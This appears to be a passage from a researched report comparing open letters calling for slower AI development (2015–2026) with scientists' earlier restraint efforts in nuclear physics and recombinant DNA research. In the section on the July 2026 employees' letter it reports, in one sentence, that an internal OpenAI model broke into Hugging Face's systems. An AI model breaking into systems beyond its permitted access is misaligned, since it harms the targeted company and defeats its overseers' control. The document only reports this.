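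More than 350 people in the AI field signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The institute's list of prominent signatories to the March letter includes none of these three, nor Geoffrey Hinton, whose name came first on the new statement. Company heads had an obvious reason to prefer the new text, since it committed them to nothing, and their companies went on training larger models. The complaint about neglecting present harms applied even more strongly to a sentence about extinction, and anyone who agreed with the sentence still had to work out what to do about it.

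A year later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risks, The Hill reported. Six signed anonymously. Their letter was not about the speed of development, but it shows how exposed employees felt in 2024, two years before many employees put their names to a letter about pace.

### A prohibition with two conditions

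On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute defined superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The request was narrower than the 2023 request because it concerned systems that did not exist yet, but the proposed prohibition had no end date.

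The signatories were also more varied politically. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, listed Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak together with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. (The announcement now carries a later date than the launch.) Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter, which put the total at almost 65,000 signatures. The count has since passed 106,000.

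The organisers seem to have expected to be accused of opposing AI. Hardin wrote that the signatories were asking for controllable tools in fields such as health and energy, "rather than slowing down AI development". Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter nevertheless called it a moratorium, which is the better word because of the two conditions.

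Russell's comparison is reasonable, but a drug company knows which trials it must run and which agency will review the results. The statement names no body that would declare a scientific consensus and gives no way to measure public buy-in. Opponents of superintelligence could therefore claim indefinitely that the conditions were unmet, and a government in a hurry to develop it could claim that they were met.

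No government has adopted the prohibition, but the coalition has broadened. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after the public learned that an internal OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would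 make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was the main reason so many people could sign, and the signatories' comments support him. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

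The letter launched with 1,134 signatories (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

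Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi quotes, compared the number of signatories with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% across the three companies. So the letter does not show what most employees think, although senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Zvi noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the signatories.

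Some critics of the letter suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their products were, or of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms can afford to follow but new competitors cannot. O'Callahan, who signed the letter, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. He is probably right, but sincere people can still support rules that favour their employers. A better reply is that the letter proposed no rules, so it is too early to say whom any rules would favour.

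Nate Soares, who had signed the letters of January 2015 and March 2023, thought the new one was too weak, calling it "decent by the standards of 2024" but "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much against a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Zvi agreed with much of this but defended the vague wording because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter.

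### What the texts asked for, and who kept signing

| Text | What would slow | For how long | Condition for resuming | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | Weapons that attack without meaningful human control | Permanently | None | Governments |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Nothing directly | No period | None | Mostly developers |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Audited safety protocols, by implication | AI companies, or governments if they fail |
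| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing directly | No period | None | Nobody named |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody named |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet; automated AI development if the need arises | Not stated | Not stated | The US government, with other countries |

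The demands became stricter at some points and milder at others. Heads of leading AI companies signed or endorsed the texts of May 2023 and July 2026, which did not restrict their current work, but few supported those of March 2023 and October 2025, which would have restricted it most. The combined signatures therefore do not show that the industry has asked for a pause.

Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed all three of the 2023 and 2025 texts. Wozniak signed the weapons letter, the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Amodei, Dragan, Dawn Song, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba signed both the extinction sentence and "Pacing the Frontier", which makes them the clearest link between the 2023 warnings and the employees' request three years later.

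Company heads changed what they were willing to propose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said, the day after the employees' letter appeared, that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that by 30 November he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". That same day Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new model to train later ones. It is harder to say whether these men changed their minds. OpenAI had already written before the 2023 letter that limits might become important "at some point", so Altman may have kept his view and decided the point had come.

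Musk's record is harder to interpret. He signed the first three texts in the table, then built his own large AI company, and in September 2026 he backed the direction of Amodei's first essay on pacing.

### What the public thinks of the pace

In the most useful recent survey, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked American adults in September 2026 whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Sixty-four per cent answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. NORC's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reported that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping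 AI under human control.

The question is balanced and short, but a person can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular measure to slow it, much as someone can think rents are too high and still oppose rent control.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to asking about policy. Its pollster, YouGov, interviewed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common answer was to slow it down. But most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China, so a politician could cite the survey for or against a slowdown. The two answers conflict unless China also slows down or people have different parts of AI in mind.

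The Future of Life Institute published its own survey just before launching the Statement on Superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing course of unregulated development.

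This survey deserves more caution, partly because a campaigning organisation commissioned it. The executive summary from the Future of Life Institute (2025) also says that nearly three-quarters of adults support "slow, heavily regulated development". That phrase combines two policies, so a respondent who wanted strict rules but did not object to speed might well have chosen it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". His figure apparently includes everyone who had not endorsed the existing course, some of whom may have had no opinion.

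### Do such letters do anything?

The letters seem to have done nothing if judged only by what their signatories requested. There is no treaty against autonomous weapons, no six-month pause took place, and building superintelligence is still legal. Any effects have been indirect, and most are hard to separate from the effects of AI progress itself.

There is only weak evidence that these calls influenced legislation. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, records a resolution in which California's legislature supported all 23 principles as guiding values. The resolution was proposed more than six years after the Asilomar conference and creates no duties for developers. The Future of Life Institute claimed that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the pause letter to urge governments to adopt UNESCO's ethical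 principles faster. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training, a requirement that resembles the oversight the letter's signatories wanted. But many other people had proposed similar measures, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Polls do not establish that the pause letter changed public opinion. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. In April, a few weeks after the letter, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults a very similar question and estimated support at 70%. The letter might have contributed to that rise, but GPT-4 was also released between the two polls, and the two organisations used different methods. Results also varied widely between polls before the letter,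 since a Harris poll in November 2022 had found 82% in favour of government regulation of AI.

In 2023 the institute guessed that developers would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one alone. Three years later more than a thousand of the developers' employees publicly described the same pressure, and two of the companies endorsed the description. Amodei then called his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", nearly the title of the letter he had signed in July. Altman agreed within hours, and on 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

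The July letter did not necessarily cause all this. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the same people at the same time, and Amodei might have written his essay anyway. But a letter could plausibly matter, because a company that wants to slow down has to know whether its rivals would do the same, and signatures from their senior scientists are fairly good evidence that they might. Some Google and OpenAI employees had already used this reasoning in a joint 2026 letter about military uses of AI. They said the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chances of a good outcome largely in response to "Pacing the Frontier", though he stressed that his numbers were guesses.

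Knowing what rivals want does not oblige them to act on it. Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". The Business Times thought safety legislation had become more likely because of the Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern about AI.

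## What happened when physicists called for restraint?

Between 1939 and 1963, physicists tried to keep dangerous results out of print, to talk the American government out of building the hydrogen bomb, and to limit how governments used and tested the weapons they had. They kept results secret for a few years, mainly in the United States, because they controlled what the journals there printed. Governments made the other decisions. President Truman bombed Japan without the warning that some of the bomb's makers had asked for, and he later pursued the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his government's leading scientific advisers. In 1963 three governments agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test, but the physicists' influence on that agreement is disputed.

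### Szilard's first attempt, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began worrying in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was alien to science, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

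In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and he wanted to keep this from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", as Szilard recalled in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

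By mid-March two teams at Columbia had detected the neutrons released in fission. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the Physical Review delayed publishing their papers. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same finding. Szilard wanted to keep withholding results, since nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

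On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would send their papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. The manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, but the French had not agreed.

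Joliot cabled back that he had studied the question and wanted to publish now. Weart reconstructs several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He expected nuclear power to come long before any bomb, and he needed discoveries to his name to raise money for it. He doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy, and a muddled American press release had led the French to think the important facts were already public.

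At Columbia, the decision was up to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, and he chose to publish. According to Szilard, this was partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had concluded that the results had leaked because he met a physicist in Illinois who knew them, but Szilard had told the man himself and pledged him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. Weart finds that this paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research followed in both countries. He says Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". That may overstate how close it came, since every nuclear physicist could already learn from Joliot's first paper what to investigate.

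### The American system of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, but he also used it as a threat. In a letter that reached President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that the paper would be published unless someone held it back. At a government meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

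That spring Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. When Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after Pegram made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton, who had worked out that a reactor would produce plutonium, a new element suitable for fission, also agreed to delay his paper. In June, however, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had predicted, because they had not noticed its connection to fission.

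Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, finally made a system for withholding papers work. He sat on a National Research Council committee and began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a small group of specialists, and the group advised whether to print them. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Henry Smyth, in the government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, stressed that the arrangement was purely voluntary and congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation". The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

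Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed only Americans to agree, and partly because he had the standing of an official scientific body behind him. The war probably mattered most. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

None of this slowed the bomb in America, and Szilard did not want it to. In the summer of 1939 he had drafted Einstein's letter urging Roosevelt to support uranium research. His secrecy was a form of nonproliferation, meant to keep others from gaining a dangerous capability while his own side hurried to develop it.

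### What the silence was worth

The kind of reactor both sides wanted needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Two candidates are heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the best German graphite, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and ruled it out. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account that the Germans came to depend on heavy water from Norway, and that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off the supply. Weart therefore thinks that if Fermi's figure had appeared in print, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

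Secrecy probably mattered less than this. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. They put Bothe's graphite at 7.7 millibarns and the graphite made for the first American reactor at 4.1. A lower number means fewer lost neutrons, and pure carbon is about 3.2. The German material contained much more boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Americans solved this problem largely because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

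The Germans also learned about the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle detected it a few months after Bothe's experiment, and the German army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review but judged purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. If the Americans had published their figure, the Germans might have started looking for purer graphite a year earlier, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it.

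Secrecy also had a drawback, because others could notice the silence. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov saw that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. But the letter would probably not have been enough by itself, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. Soviet spies had already obtained a British government report which found that a bomb was feasible.

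In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, at first suspected the British material was a trap. Stalin signed an order for a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Espionage therefore seems to have mattered more than the physicists' silence. Holloway also describes how published research helped two Soviet physicists, who relied on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium fuel. Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published it.

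### Asking for a warning, 1945

By 1945 the bomb was almost finished, and the question was how to use it. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached the project's laboratory in Chicago, the physicist James Franck formed a committee of seven, including Szilard, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

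Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory finished the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, usually called the Franck Report, on 11 June 1945. The report argued that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the facts behind it, and that an arms race was certain without international control. It also argued that using the bomb in a surprise attack would make such control harder to negotiate, since other countries would have less reason to trust the United States. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

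Five days later four other physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The bomb might fail in front of observers, and there were very few bombs to spare. The Interim Committee kept to its decision. Because physicists had given contradictory advice, the government could follow its own preference and still say that it had consulted them.

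Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. This was milder than Franck's request because it still allowed for the bombing of a city. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it until August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

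The laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists that month. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular answer, chosen by 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could describe either an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of Hiroshima.

The Chicago scientists had time to think about all this because they had solved most of their own technical problems, as CERN Courier points out. Having done that work, they had little left to bargain with. A physicist could withhold a paper from publication in 1940, but by July 1945 the army already had the bomb.

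Franck's committee correctly predicted an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report. The United States had proposed international control in 1946, but Stalin strongly suspected that the proposal was a scheme to preserve the American monopoly.

### Refusing to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived an American plan for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met at the end of October 1949, and all eight advised against the programme.

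The advisers who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected that its power had no natural limit, so its main use would be to kill civilians in enormous numbers. They also thought atomic bombs already gave the United States an adequate means of retaliation. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied their opposition to a proposal that other countries join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

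The commission itself split three to two against the crash programme. The military leadership, influential members of Congress and some physicists, notably Edward Teller, wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on it would go ahead. The Soviet Union's ability to build one too seems to have settled the matter for him. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

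Holloway's research makes it hard to believe that American example alone would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, began work on one as soon as he had tested his first atomic bomb, months before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who had the crucial idea for the design tested in 1953, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought their work "absolutely necessary" for a balance of power. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The Independent dismisses the idea that American restraint might have halted the arms race as hollow.

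That verdict is convincing against the majority's hope of leading by example, but less so against Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which depended less on Soviet goodwill. A country would have had to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and a test would have been hard to hide. Nobody offered Stalin the pledge, though he would probably have refused it, given what he thought of the 1946 proposal.

The physicists had one power of their own, which was to refuse to do the work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but others carried on. Hans Bethe at first declined to join the hydrogen bomb project but took part after the Korean War began. Fermi had called the weapon evil, but he went back to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 and worked on it. Refusal would have delayed the bomb only if nearly everyone capable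 of designing it had refused, and Teller would never have done so.

### The manifesto, Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The 11 signatories, almost all of them scientists, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Rotblat signed, and so did Joliot, who in 1939 had thought the bomb too distant to justify withholding a paper.

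The scientists' meetings began in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 participants from both sides of the Cold War. They became a regular series named after the village. Several participants also advised their governments, but they came as private individuals, so they could try out ideas that no diplomat had authorised.

The chemist Linus Pauling, another signatory of the manifesto, chose public pressure instead. In 1957 he began collecting scientists' signatures for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, arguing that radioactive fallout was harming people's health worldwide. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 names from dozens of countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late that year, though the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that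 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The best evidence for Pugwash's influence concerns inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about how to check that neither was testing underground. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, and in December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three on Soviet soil. This evidence is limited because the negotiations over underground tests then failed, and the 1963 treaty left such tests out and so needed no stations.

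Pauling's petition was followed by a test ban treaty, but other events also pushed governments toward one. The petition helped to keep fallout in the news, and the Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on the day the treaty came into force. But the public was alarmed about fallout before he began the petition. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave Khrushchev and President Kennedy a pressing reason to find something they could agree on. Scientists probably made a ban easier to ask for and to negotiate, but it is difficult to show that the treaty would not have happened without them.

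The treaty also required little of the governments that signed it, because they could go on developing weapons underground. It greatly reduced fallout, which Pauling had complained about. It did not slow the arms race much, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

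## What happened when biologists called for restraint?

Biologists held back their own field more successfully than the physicists did, mainly because the people who were worried were also doing the experiments. In 1974 they put off two kinds of genetic engineering for about seven months, then worked under strict safety rules for several years. In 2012 influenza researchers stopped some experiments for a year. A consensus against making genetically edited babies lasted three years before a Chinese scientist ignored it. Since December 2024 biologists have also urged one another not to create "mirror" bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make.

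### From one experiment to a public warning

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources with enzymes and joining the pieces into a single molecule. They can then put that molecule into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

The controversy began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. He wanted to transfer DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg at first dismissed Pollack's worries, but then discussed them with friends and colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

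In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier way to combine genes. Boyer described their results that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, where someone remarked that "now we can combine any DNA". Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last half-day of the conference, those still there took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish the letter. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules for this research.

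The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues in April 1974. He recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell other scientists to hold off. The group did so in a July letter with 11 signatories, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, which might help the viral DNA spread. The letter advised scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, and said the rest of the field could carry on.

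The moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and his co-signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

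*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that everyone observed the moratorium. Berg and Singer both helped organise the conference that followed, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped an experiment already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions. Scientists who disliked the moratorium could expect a meeting about ending it within months, so defying it would have gained them little. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists who wanted to do experiments had been telephoning Berg for materials, so the people asking for restraint probably controlled some of the supplies.

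### The Asilomar conference

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre that the AI principles of 2017 are named after. About 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries attended, almost all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Three working groups had prepared proposals. The group on plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange, wanted an elaborate system of classification and monitoring. The virus group thought existing cancer-laboratory rules were enough for most experiments, though one member, Andrew Lewis, disagreed and asked for safer viruses first. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, who had chaired the Gordon Conference, asked him what had changed in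 six months.

Nobody had data to show how serious the hazards were, because the experiments that would reveal them were often the ones scientists had agreed not to do. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, moved the discussion forward by promoting "biological containment", which meant engineering bacteria and viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Some participants worked into the night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. This gave the organisers an alternative to either stopping the experiments or accepting the risk.

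Lawyers also pushed the scientists to act by warning them about their liability if someone fell ill. One of them, Alexander Capron, said that "this group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio", because the decision belonged to society. According to Fredrickson, the warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter before somebody else did. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and shortly before lunch on 27 February the participants approved it with only four or five hands raised against it. The opponents included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Cohen complained that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

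### Matching the precautions to the risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* replaced the moratorium with a rule that containment should match the estimated risk "as closely as possible", and it set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
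| Low | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure lower than outside | Ones with much less ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |

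Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment. Copying mammal DNA required moderate containment and the use of weakened bacteria, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

The participants expected their first estimates of risk to be wrong. They therefore wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and revised as evidence came in, and they asked for research on how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. Molecular biologists did not normally study this, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

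The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. The moratorium had begun in July 1974, and its organisers ended it on schedule in February 1975.

In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which graded laboratories from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, facilities that handle the deadliest known germs. They also graded the bacteria by how well they survived outside the laboratory. For the middle grade, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive on average, and for the top grade researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money.

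At least one laboratory breached the NIH rules. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The breach seems to have been inadvertent, but it happened during a race for a commercially valuable gene, and outsiders learned of it only later.

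### Cambridge holds its own hearings

The public had played almost no part in this until 23 June 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a new genetics laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, suggested that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Councillors asked the scientists whether there was zero risk and were unhappy with answers about probabilities.

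On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by activists who opposed the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months. Meanwhile seven residents with no experience of biological research, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, studied the question. They visited laboratories, watched Nobel laureates debate and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony.

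In December they agreed unanimously that the research should continue under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the Cambridge City Council made this law in February 1977 and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The ordinance required laboratories, among other things, to write a safety manual and train their staff. None of the 16 bills introduced in Congress by 1978 became law. The National Library of Medicine's overview states that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s did, but this is incorrect because the Cambridge ordinance passed.

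The Cambridge review is some of the best evidence that outsiders can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have enough time. It also did the local industry no obvious harm. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and that the settled rules helped attract Biogen.
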